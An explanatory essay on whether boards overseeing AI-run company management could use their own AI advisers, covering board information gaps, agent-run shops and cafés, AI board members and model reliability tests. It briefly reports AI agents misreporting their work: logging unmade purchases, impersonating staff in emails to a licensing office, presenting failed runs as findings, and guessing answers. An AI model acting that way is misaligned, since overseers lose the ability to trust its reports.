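# Board-side AI advisers as a counterweight to AI-run company management

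## Why do directors know less than management, and what changes when management is AI?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company for them. The board holds final authority, but it appoints a chief executive to run the business with a team of other executives (together, "management"). It meets a few times a year to review their work and settle the largest questions. An old weakness of this arrangement is that directors judge management mainly on information that management supplies.

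AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, now run a handful of small businesses. A company has agent management when AI agents make the operating decisions that human executives would otherwise make, and report on them to the board. Directors already know less than management, and agent management could make this problem much worse. One proposed remedy is a board-side adviser, an AI system that works for the directors, not for management, and analyses what management does and reports. But much of the problem it would have to fix predates AI and comes from the way boards work.

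### Monitoring, advising and the board pack

A board monitors management and advises it. Monitoring means judging management, which involves checking that the accounts are accurate and that the company obeys the law, setting executives' pay, and replacing the chief executive if things go badly enough. Advising means helping management decide well, for example on whether to buy a competitor or how to respond to a new technology. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026), a study of how the boards of large American companies spend their time, cites the rule of thumb "noses in, fingers out", meaning that directors should look closely at the business but leave management to run it.

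Most directors of large companies are outsiders with a full-time job elsewhere, and often with seats on other boards. Companies want them for their independence. An executive who sits on the board depends on the chief executive for career advancement and is often paid according to short-term results, so he or she is badly placed to question the chief executive or the focus on short-term results. But an outsider who visits eight times a year misses the informal conversations that executives hear at work. Outside directors learn about the company largely from the board pack, the papers that management prepares before each meeting. Management chooses which figures to include, what to compare them with, and how much space each subject gets.

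Economists call this a principal-agent problem, where a "principal" hands work to an "agent" who knows more about it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that the principal can never check everything, because full information costs too much and the principal usually hired the agent for knowledge the principal lacks. So delegation always involves some information gap, the difference between what management knows about the company and what the board knows. To close it completely, the board would have to repeat management's work.

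### Three parts of the information gap

Dividing the gap into access, capacity and skill is useful because a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged or even make them worse.

Access means whether a fact reaches the directors at all, and it can fail even within the board. Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software supplier through which hackers got into government systems, sued its directors for neglecting cybersecurity. The directors answered that a board committee was responsible for it. As Shapira and colleagues recount, the shareholders showed that this committee had never raised cybersecurity with the full board in the two years before the attack.

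Capacity is the time and attention directors have for the information that reaches them. Skill is the ability to understand what that information means. Kolt gives the example of a company that hires an outside engineer and cannot itself judge whether the engineer met the safety standards. The company may have every document and weeks to read them, and still be unable to tell whether the work met the standards.

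Shapira and colleagues describe a typical board of about ten people that meets about eight times a year, and neither figure has changed much in decades. S&P 500 boards averaged 7.7 meetings in 2024, slightly fewer than ten years before. Committee meetings have not made up the difference. The researchers counted board and committee meetings by hand for 24 of the largest companies, and found about 38 a year in 2015 and about 35 in 2023. Over the same period, regulators, courts and investors kept adding subjects that boards must oversee, including cybersecurity, climate risk and AI.

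Board packs have grown accordingly. A director of a large company receives around 600 pages before a meeting and spends three to four hours on them, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. In 2024, 57% of directors in one survey had trouble recognising the key messages in their papers, up from 50% a year earlier, and 42% thought management was not upfront enough about bad news. Shapira and colleagues take these figures from Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing board papers and so benefits if the packs look bad. But in the researchers' own interviews, a director of a relatively small S&P 500 company also reported receiving 800 pages per meeting.

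Drawing on research into decision-making, Shapira and colleagues argue that directors who are given too much to read fall back on shortcuts. They question the chief executive less and stop looking for alternative explanations. Switching between unrelated technical subjects adds to the strain, and a director who has worked hard on cybersecurity may feel entitled to put less effort into everything else. Excess material also gives managers an easy way to hide a damaging fact, because putting it on page 412 counts as disclosure even if the board never notices it.

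Shapira and colleagues think that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. In their view, directors reach that point later than ordinary readers because they have experience, reputations to protect and money to hire experts, but they still reach it.

That last step is their guess, because the finding comes from research on decision-makers in general and they do not measure where the point lies for directors.

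The researchers consider the shortage of meeting time more serious. Even if all ten directors had read and understood everything, they would have only a few hours together to discuss it, and a faster way to read the board pack would not lengthen the meeting. Boards under this pressure practise what the researchers call defensive agenda-setting, putting on the agenda whatever a court or regulator might later ask about. In 2024, 80% of surveyed directors thought their agenda was stuck in detail at the expense of the big picture, up from 71% in 2022.

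### Businesses that AI agents run today

AI agents already manage businesses on a very small scale. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, began with a vending machine experiment, Project Vend, in the offices of the AI company Anthropic, then opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Humans do the physical work, and Andon Labs formally employs those at the San Francisco shop.

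The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini model and started in mid-April 2026 with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that within a month it had spent more than $16,000 of that and made $5,700 in sales. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs attributed this to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can work with at one time. Once an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no record of placing it. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the fees for running the model match or exceed the takings on many days. These results make it less likely that the early losses were just set-up costs.

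The San Francisco shop Andon Market has an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna recommended dismissing a worker, and that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The worker, dismissed in August, had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of a policy that it had written itself, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

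Luna has also written something like a management report. Thirteen days after the shop opened, Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, said that revenue was growing. Almost any new shop could report this, because its revenue starts at zero. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) had relayed a visiting reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

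Skyfall AI, another San Francisco start-up, is trying something closer to ordinary corporate management. In July it planned to buy a small online business for up to $1 million, give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and double revenue in six months, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Humans would handle only legal chores such as signing documents and filing taxes. By November Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses, and its network of agents, called Steve, was running them. But humans had kept a larger role than planned. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

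Skyfall AI's results are better than Andon Labs', and they also show why management's figures need careful reading. One business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%. In its press release, Skyfall dates that growth to "the last quarter" but says Steve has been in charge for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before the agents took over. The release gives only the percentage, so the increase could be a small amount of money. Skyfall also says in the release that revenue at another business has "stabilized" after a five-year decline, while Stanciuc reports that it is still 3% below its level at purchase. Both statements can be true, but a director who had seen only the release would have a more favourable impression. The third business is too new to judge.

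In these businesses, the people who built the agents also oversee them, and they can look at anything they like. None of the businesses has an outside board that meets to review a pack of papers. Any account of how a part-time board would fare with agents running a large company therefore has to be extrapolated from how agents differ from executives.

### Agents and executives as objects of oversight

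The most obvious difference is the number of decisions. Skyfall co-founder Sam Pasupalak, quoted by PYMNTS, estimates that a human chief executive makes hundreds of decisions a week. If the board meets eight times a year, that is well over a thousand decisions between meetings. AI agents work around the clock and in parallel, and their mistakes multiply at the same pace. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona once placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours. At that speed, a quarterly summary has to leave out nearly everything, and whoever writes it gains power over what the board sees.

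Boards also lose pay as one of their tools for steering management. Bonuses and shares make human executives richer when shareholders are. Kolt points out that this works on self-interest, which an AI agent arguably lacks. Giving it self-interest would create the conflict of interest that such pay is meant to cure. A board can still replace an agent, but the prospect of replacement may not improve its conduct beforehand. With weaker incentives, boards must rely more on monitoring, just as monitoring gets harder.

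Kolt adds that human agents tend to fail through disloyalty, while AI agents often fail through incompetence. Most of what went wrong at the café was incompetence, such as when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. But PYMNTS reports that the agent also impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, which is hard to explain as incompetence. A board would have to watch for both incompetence and disloyalty.

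The agent's explanations are also hard for directors to judge. Human executives rationalise too, but directors have spent their lives learning to notice when a person is being evasive. A language model asked why it did something generates its answer the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the answer matches whatever produced the decision. A fluent, sensible reason is therefore weak evidence that it was the real one. Kolt asks whether sub-agents should have to disclose things only to the agent that appointed them or also to the human at the top. If they disclose things only to the agent, the board learns about their work through an intermediary that it already struggles to check.

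Agents can, however, leave a far better record than people do. In Skyfall's design, each proposed action can include a forecast and a confidence level. Software checks the action against a set of rules and sorts it into one of four levels: carry it out, carry it out and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. For instance, an owner might let refunds of up to $30 go through and hold larger ones for approval. The rule that applied stays attached to the decision. Few human executives write down a dated forecast for every choice they make, and a board that had such forecasts could see how often management was right. Stanciuc describes two of Steve's agents passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. That sort of dispute seldom reaches the board pack in a human company, but directors could find it in the agents' log.

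Logs have limits too. They record what the agent wrote, which may differ from what happened. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that ran errands for a *Fortune* conference, noted items as procured when it had not procured them. Skyfall's system has also learned some of its rules over time, so an action can comply with a rule that no human wrote.

A board could also rerun an agent's decision using the saved model, instructions and data, then change one fact to see whether the outcome changes. For example, it could test whether the agent would still have recommended an acquisition if the seller's forecast had been 10% lower. An executive can only give an opinion about that, influenced by knowing how things turned out. But the rerun needs everything as it stood on the day, and Skyfall AI describes Steve as rewriting its own code and instructions as it goes. Models also have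 some randomness in their output, so a board would want many reruns.

So agent management could improve the board's access to facts while leaving directors with far more than 600 pages to read, and with questions about software that few of them have the skill to ask. Ten part-time directors won't read the complete log of a company whose agents never stop working, or rerun hundreds of its decisions. Another AI system could, so the simplest form of the proposal is to give the board AI too.

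## What is a board-side AI adviser, and what do boards use today?

Many directors already use AI for board work, mostly to read and question the papers that management sends them. Whether such a tool counts as a board-side adviser depends on who controls it. How much it can help depends on what information it can access, because a tool that reads only management's papers has only management's account.

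The table lists five arrangements in order of reach, from an assistant for one director to a system that takes part in the board's decisions. The rows on direct access and continuous monitoring describe how such systems would work if the board controlled them.

| Arrangement | Who buys it | Who configures it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private chatbot | The director | The director | Whatever the director uploads, usually the board pack, plus public information |
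| Tool in the board's document portal | The company | The software vendor and company staff | Papers that management has put on the portal, including old ones |
| Adviser with its own access to records | The board | Someone who answers to the board | Ledgers, contracts and agents' logs |
| Continuous monitor | A board committee | Someone who answers to the committee | The same records, as they change |
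| AI with a seat or a vote | The company or its main shareholder | Company staff or an outside supplier | Board papers, and often the discussion itself |

A board seat doesn't give an AI access to company records. An AI director that reads only board papers can vote on an acquisition, yet it may have less information about the company than a non-voting adviser with access to the ledger.

### Chatbots and board portals

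Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School spoke to more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads between June and September 2024. Very few had made AI part of their board duties, but the researchers' article for Board Agenda describes some who had. A Swiss chair runs his papers through ChatGPT before meetings to get questions and options for discussion. An Austrian chair asked a model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. That company's management now routinely includes scenarios in its proposals.

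Other chairs use AI to check decisions the board has already reached. One in the Netherlands asked Anthropic's Claude to re-examine four conclusions. Its answers matched the board's on three, and the directors revisited the fourth. A Finnish chair became more confident in the board's strategy because ChatGPT's recommendations matched it. That confidence may be misplaced if ChatGPT was given the same material as the board, since the match would then be weak evidence that the material was right.

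A director who uses a private chatbot picks the model, writes the prompts and need not tell anyone, but risks disclosing confidential information. Bob Profusek, a lawyer and lead independent director at two companies, warns in Prince's *The AI-Enabled Board* that a busy director who pastes an 80-page memo into a chatbot for a summary may breach a confidentiality agreement. He adds that sharing deal terms this way could create an insider-trading problem.

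Companies can reduce that risk by offering AI inside the board portal, the software through which directors receive their papers. Jeanne Beliveau-Dunn, who sits on several boards, told Prince that all the traditional portals, such as Diligent, now have AI versions that summarise data and spot trends. Birchall reports in *Bots in the boardroom* (2026) that Diligent's clients are also asking for AI specialists, such as an expert on the Middle East, to fill gaps in directors' knowledge.

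At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks the AI to argue against every deal. Diligent's head, Brian Stafford, says this spares the humans an awkward role. But because the AI objects every time, its objection is no sign that a deal is bad. The directors still have to judge whether its arguments are good, and if the AI has only the deal papers, it may miss the worst problems.

Stafford also told Birchall about a chief executive who loved the idea of Diligent's board bot and asked whether it could cost half of what he pays his directors. "I want to make them nervous," he said. He was half joking, but a bot bought for that reason would not be meant to help the board keep the chief executive in check.

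In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Birchall, citing *The Times*, reports that directors and executives both use it to plan agendas, prepare analysis before high-level meetings and counter human bias. It isn't a board-side adviser, because the executives whom the board oversees also use it.

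### How many boards use AI?

Surveys differ widely on how much boards use AI. *Using AI in the Boardroom* (DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz) reports that 35% of 556 directors told the accounting firm PwC in its 2025 survey that their boards had incorporated AI into oversight. OnBoard (2026), which sells board software, reports that 92% of directors use AI for board work, up from 69% a year earlier. Its survey covered 531 people who work in governance, not all of them directors, and closed on 1 June 2026.

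Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), the July issue of its Board Practices Quarterly, reports a survey of 92 public and 14 private companies conducted in March and April 2026. The respondents were mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers, who run a board's paperwork. Among the public companies, 47% did not expressly support AI in board work, 25% permitted it without providing standard tools, and only 8% made company-approved tools available. When asked, 71% did not know whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related tasks in the previous six months.

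The three results conflict less than they appear to because the surveys measured different things. OnBoard counted individuals who use AI for any board work, PwC asked about the board's oversight role, and Deloitte's respondents were mostly describing what other people do. Many directors could be using private chatbots without the company secretary's knowledge. OnBoard's 92% is still probably too high for boards in general, since a software vendor's survey is likely to attract people who already like software.

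Board Intelligence, another software vendor, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Birchall reports that 49% of the directors surveyed say their board is actively reviewing which decisions humans should keep. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026), who works for Board Intelligence, takes that figure as a sign that dividing work between directors and AI is already a practical question. But the figure measures discussion, which a board can have without using any AI.

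These numbers are little help in judging how much of the company's information the tools can access. Deloitte asked about tasks such as summarising papers and preparing questions for management, but not whether any tool could open the company's own records.

### Direct access to company records

An adviser with its own read access could read but not change the ledger, the contracts and, if AI agents run the company, the agents' logs. If the board pack reports a 12% rise in sales, a chatbot that sees only the pack can check whether that figure agrees with the others in it, while an adviser with access to the invoices can check whether the sales happened, if the invoices are genuine. The board, or someone who answers to it, would have to configure this adviser, because otherwise management could decide which folders it opens.

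A continuous monitor reads the same kind of records without waiting for a question. The audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, might want an alert whenever a large payment goes to a new supplier or results fall far short of an agent's forecast. This would suit a company managed by AI agents especially well, because a director wouldn't know which of the agents' many decisions to ask about. The committee has to decide what triggers an alert. If the threshold is too low, directors get too much to read, and if it is too high, they may take the lack of alerts as a sign that all is well.

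Jørgensen expects AI to move boards from periodic reviews towards real-time monitoring of risk, performance and compliance. DeNicola and colleagues expect directors to start requesting and analysing data that management has not previously shared. These are predictions, but they describe summarising and benchmarking tools as available to directors now.

### AI observers and directors

A few boards gave AI a role before most directors had used chatbots. In 2014 the venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm a vote on its investments. Shekshnia and Yakubovich consider the algorithm little more than a fast data analyst, whose recommendations the human directors then weighed.

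In 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group, created a non-voting board seat for Aiden Insight, an AI "board observer" developed by the technology company G42. Aiden analyses the board's discussion as it happens, so it can use how executives answer when directors press them, which no board pack contains. The minutes record its contributions.

Shekshnia and Yakubovich nevertheless think that tools of this kind struggle with nuance, cannot argue for their recommendations and often avoid contentious debates. Avoiding such debates would be a serious fault in an adviser meant to challenge management. But it may partly result from the instructions the tools are given, since the AI that argues against every deal does so because a director told it to.

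Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and gave an AI system a vote on its board. The fund holds the state's stakes in businesses such as oil, railways and uranium mining, and the government, which owns the fund, elects its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced the system, SKAI, on 2 October 2025 as an independent board member. SKAI analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents the fund has accumulated. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio.

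SKAI first took part in a board meeting on 17 October 2025, chaired by the prime minister, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items". But Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. SKAI was still on the board as a pilot in November 2026.

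Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakh company law allows only a "natural person", meaning a human being, to be a director. Samruk-Kazyna replied to an association of minority shareholders by citing a separate law, under which the fund's sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov answers that this law determines who chooses the directors but doesn't change the rule about who may be one.

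Ospanov also raises a problem that matters more for oversight, which is that humans have to upload SKAI's papers, configure its part in meetings and sign its ballot when the board votes in writing. A court might see this as delegating a director's duties, which Kazakh law forbids. Whoever does these jobs could also influence the vote by choosing the documents or wording the question.

Even if an AI could lawfully vote, its vote would give the other directors no new information, so the benefit to the board is not obvious. Pippa Begg, chief executive of Board Intelligence, told Birchall that AI could eventually interrupt a meeting to disagree with the directors, but called a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

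The Times of Central Asia reports that on 11 November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who had called SKAI's appointment "a quantum leap", on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The suspicion is unproven, and the detention is not evidence of SKAI's quality, good or bad, because regulations and past board decisions are unlikely to show signs of corruption. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026) reports that on 1 December the country's president criticised the fund's boards of directors as ineffective and called for comprehensive reform.

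### A simulated board meeting

Shekshnia and Yakubovich have also tested a board made up entirely of AI agents. In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (2025), six boards of human executives and one of AI agents considered the same business case. The AI agents followed standard board procedure and interacted through a structured memory system. Stern's *Aye, robot* (2026) adds that the boards had the same agenda and a two-hour meeting, and that the researchers took a transcript.

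Human experts and AI assessors then rated all seven boards on eight criteria. Four concerned substance: the quality of the decision, how easily a company could implement it, the use of facts and the depth of discussion. The other four were the chair's performance, participation, the fairness of the process and how much the board learned as a group.

The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. Assessors found that the human boards had engaged little with their papers and "circled around options" without settling on a strategy. The AI board cited figures from the documents and resolved discrepancies between them during the meeting. It did worse at the informal and interpersonal side of governance. The researchers conclude that AI boards won't replace human boards but can already help them rehearse discussions and find blind spots.

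The result on the use of board papers is the most convincing, because it matches what directors report about their own reading. The overall ranking is less convincing, because there was only one AI board and nobody can tell how much a second would have differed. AI assessors may also favour text that resembles their own, although the human experts criticised the human boards too.

A simulated meeting also cannot show whether a decision was right, since no company carries it out, and it leaves out the conflict between board and management. Every board received the same case, and no executive stood to lose a bonus if the directors noticed a particular number. BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consultancy BCG, makes a similar point about laboratory studies of AI in business, noting that real executives face shifting problems, often with insufficient or inaccurate data. An AI board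 that reconciles two figures in its papers could not tell if both were false.

### Independence from management

Of the arrangements these boards use, only the director's private chatbot is outside management's control. It is still only partly independent, because most of the material it is given comes from management. A director can make it more independent by adding outside material. DeNicola and colleagues suggest comparing management's claims with competitors' public disclosures and market data, which would show, for example, whether a fall in sales hit the whole industry.

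The same authors advise directors to use AI only in a secure environment that the company has approved. They suggest that lawyers consider whether management should review directors' prompts, and that directors take any conflict between the AI's analysis and management's figures to a designated contact in management. These steps protect confidential data and clear up innocent mistakes quickly. But if management reviews the prompts, it can see what directors are worried about, which would be very useful to managers with something to hide.

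Management also plays a large part in teaching boards about AI. In Deloitte's survey, 77% of public-company respondents said that in the previous six months their board had improved its knowledge of AI through management briefings or education sessions at meetings. Only 26% mentioned presentations by outside experts.

SKAI has the title of independent director, but the fund's management uses the same name for its own AI. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* reports that Zhakupov told the government the fund was building a company-wide system called SKAI, with assistants for finance, procurement, investments and other work. One part, SKAI Data, provides real-time production and financial figures from four of the fund's companies. If the board's SKAI can use those figures, it has better access to company data than a chatbot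 that reads board packs, but only through a system that management runs.

None of these boards oversees management by AI agents. Lloyds, IHC and Samruk-Kazyna all have human executives, and the small businesses that agents run have no outside directors to advise. Samruk-Kazyna may move closer to agent management, since Zhakupov planned for AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years. If the fund's new head keeps that plan, its directors would use one part of SKAI to judge decisions that another part had helped to make.

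## How could an adviser of its own help the board?

An early argument for giving boards their own AI, made before ChatGPT, was more about directors' reluctance to disagree than their lack of information. Kamalnath (2020), in *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence*, points to Enron and WorldCom, American companies whose independent directors failed to prevent their collapse. Legal rules define independence mainly by financial ties to the company, so a director without any usually qualifies. But directors who serve together for years and move in the same social circles come to treat each other as friends, which makes them slow to challenge one another or the chief executive. The psychologist Irving Janis called the result groupthink, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically.

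An AI system has no personal ties to directors. Kamalnath argues that it could give them a view independent of the chief executive, and that a director who hesitates to voice a doubt could use the AI's recommendation as a reason to raise it. The second benefit is more convincing, because language models often agree with the user, so directors who consult one after making up their minds may just get their own view back. Kamalnath gives the example of Einstein, an AI that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, used in Monday meetings to check his executives' updates. Benioff said it had identified one executive who needed attention, but Salesforce sells Einstein, so he had a reason to praise it.

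*The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on information. With tools that search and combine company data and public information, directors could find problems themselves and raise them first. The paper cites a Deloitte study from about twenty years earlier, which found a surprising mismatch between the information directors considered important to performance and what they received.

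Jørgensen, writing with Marlen Heide of the World Economic Forum, expects AI to weaken management's control over what directors see. Directors could then spend less of each meeting receiving information and more of it challenging that information, which would help with the shortage of meeting time that Shapira and colleagues consider so serious. Jørgensen and Heide also expect the standard for directors to rise, because a board that could have found a risk with available tools will struggle to justify having missed it. Jørgensen's employer sells software and would profit from such a standard. But Larcker and colleagues, who took no payment for their article, also expect people to demand much more diligence of directors.

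### From reading the pack to checking it

An adviser that reads everything mostly addresses the directors' limited capacity. It reads all 600 pages of a board pack, brings together information on the same subject from different papers, and lists the most important points with page numbers so that directors can check them. A damaging fact on page 412 is then much more likely to come up at the meeting. Kamalnath mentions a 2011 Australian case, *ASIC v Healey*, in which directors complained that a very large pack had buried crucial information.

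Bana and Julka (2026) suggest in *The rise of AI board members* that the adviser also read the packs from earlier meetings to find inconsistencies between them. If management promised in March that a warehouse would open in June, and in September gives a date next spring without mentioning the delay, few directors will remember the first date.

An adviser that reads management's material can't recover what management left out of it, though. In the first version Kamalnath describes, management itself enters the information directors would normally receive.

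Every total that management puts in a board pack combines many individual records with decisions about what to count. To find omissions, the adviser has to add up those records itself, compare the result with the pack and trace any difference to particular entries. Larcker and colleagues expect audit committees to have tools that look for possible fraud and for weak internal controls, the routine safeguards against error and theft. They write that directors whose AI had access to all of the company's data could, in theory, find out practically anything management could.

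When AI agents manage a company, the adviser could also check their logs against invoices and delivery records. This check would probably have caught the purchases that Vendo recorded but never made. But it works only if those invoices and delivery records are reliable, and management may have influenced them too.

A correct figure can also mislead directors who have nothing to compare it with. Bana and Julka note that even diligent executives may leave this context out of their board papers. An adviser can add it from competitors' disclosures, industry benchmarks and economic data. This gives the board facts that management didn't supply (access) and helps directors understand the facts that management did supply (skill).

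Larcker and colleagues apply this to executive pay. Boards usually compare it with pay at a group of similar companies, and a favorable choice of companies can justify higher pay. With AI, the committee that sets pay could change the group during the meeting and see how much the result changes. AI agents aren't paid, but an agent that picks the competitors in its own performance report can make its results look better in the same way. The method works less well where the main competitors are private companies, which publish much less information.

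Forecasts depend on assumptions that part-time directors rarely have time to vary. An adviser that has management's forecasting model can change one assumption at a time and see which ones change the conclusion. Suppose a new warehouse pays for itself in four years if sales grow by 8% a year, but never if they grow by 5%. The board then knows that it should discuss growth, even if most of management's paper is about construction costs. This mainly makes up for a lack of skill, since an expert would have known which assumption to question. Bana and Julka suggest applying the same method to past decisions, to see whether another choice would have turned out better.

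Larcker and colleagues also expect AI to suggest questions for each agenda item, and perhaps the analysis that would help answer them. A director who knows nothing about software could then ask what an engineer would ask. Understanding the answer is harder, so Kamalnath insists that the adviser show its reasons.

The model for such an adviser is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Manipal Hospital in India used to choose cancer treatments. Watson ranked a patient's options in two minutes, while the doctors typically took a day or more, and it listed the studies behind each recommendation. In one case it ranked an oral drug first, when doctors would usually have considered chemotherapy. IBM's internal documents later showed that Watson had also recommended some unsafe and incorrect treatments. A surprising recommendation could therefore be an insight or a dangerous mistake, and the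 doctors needed the studies to tell which. Directors would also need to see the evidence behind each finding, such as an invoice or contract clause.

In an experiment at the Austrian company Giesswein, researchers brought AI into executives' meetings. Bana and Julka write that the AI interrupted habitual thinking and slowed decisions enough for people to reflect, which may have been more valuable than its answers. This happened only when people engaged with it critically.

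An adviser might also improve reports before it reads them, because managers who expect a check have less reason to misstate anything. Suppose an executive would gain $100,000 by hiding a loss and would lose $1 million if the board found out. Hiding it pays on average if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If an internal auditor samples 50 of the quarter's 10,000 refunds, the chance of picking a particular false one is 0.5%. An adviser could read all 10,000, and even if it recognised only half of the false ones, the chance of discovery would rise to 50%.

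This reasoning is weaker for agents, which earn no bonus and may be indifferent to replacement. An agent that knows about the checks might still take them into account, because a discovered misstatement would interfere with the goal set by its instructions. But that is a guess about how models behave, and a board shouldn't rely on it.

### A retailer with a stable margin

A hypothetical example shows how the checks fit together. AI agents manage an online homeware shop. Its third-quarter board pack reports sales of $10 million and a gross margin of 30%, both unchanged from the second quarter. Gross margin is the share of sales revenue left after paying for the goods. The directors have no obvious reason to ask about either figure.

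The adviser first checks the customer invoices, which do add up to $10 million. But suppliers charged $7.5 million for the goods sold, up from $7.2 million the quarter before, which should have pushed the margin down. It didn't because the agents deducted more in rebates, the money that suppliers pay back to companies that buy a lot from them. They deducted $0.5 million from costs in the third quarter, up from $0.2 million in the second. The adviser reads the contracts and finds that the extra $0.3 million comes from one supplier, which will pay it only if the retailer buys another $2 million of stock by the end of December. Without that rebate, the margin is 27%.

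The next adjustment is for returns, which the agents subtract from sales on the day they pay the refund. At the end of September the retailer owed customers $0.4 million in refunds for returned goods that were too damaged to resell, up from nothing at the end of June. Counting those refunds brings the margin down to 24%.

| Invented figures, $ million | Second quarter | Third quarter in the board pack | Third quarter after the adviser's checks |
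|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Refunds owed to customers | 0 | Not counted | 0.4 |
| Suppliers' invoices for goods sold | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Rebates deducted from costs | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gross profit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gross margin | 30% | 30% | 24% |

The board now knows that goods cost about 4% more for the same sales, that returns have jumped, and that the margin looks stable partly because of a rebate the retailer hasn't earned. This could have happened without anyone lying, since accounting rules can allow a company to count a rebate early if it will probably earn it, and the treatment of refunds could be a mistake. But an agent instructed to keep the margin at 30% would also have had a reason to choose both treatments.

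Directors can then ask whether the agents plan to buy the extra $2 million of stock because customers want it or to get a $0.3 million rebate. Competitors' results may show whether suppliers raised prices for everyone. The adviser can also rerun the forecast with a lower margin. If the agents expect fourth-quarter sales of $12 million at a 30% margin, gross profit would be $3.6 million, but at 24% it would be about $2.9 million.

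A good human analyst could do all this, and "Board 3.0", a proposal for boards with more time and resources, would give directors such analysts. AI's advantage is that it could repeat the exercise every month for every supplier and product line.

### Are current models good enough analysts?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In an October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied Epoch's standards for its employees, and a score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted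 it.

In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented those failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. A board-side adviser that couldn't open a folder of invoices might similarly report the invoices missing, and directors could accuse management of something the adviser had caused.

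In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task either. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of model capabilities. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

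The trouble with key findings counts against the simplest use of an adviser, which is choosing the ten points that matter from 600 pages. The results are more encouraging for checking figures against records. Hong and colleagues report that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. Reconciling a margin with invoices is fairly well defined, but deciding whether a six-point fall should alarm the board takes judgement.

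Epoch's standard is also stricter than a board needs. Epoch compared the models with full-time specialists, while the alternative for most boards is a director who spends three or four hours on the whole board pack. Flawed analysis can be better than none if directors can find the flaws. The models also keep improving. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

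An AI adviser may also guess. Larcker and colleagues warned in March 2025 that models don't always indicate when they lack the information to answer, and may respond from whatever data are at hand. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on factual knowledge, so a model can do well on that measure and still guess when it lacks the answer.

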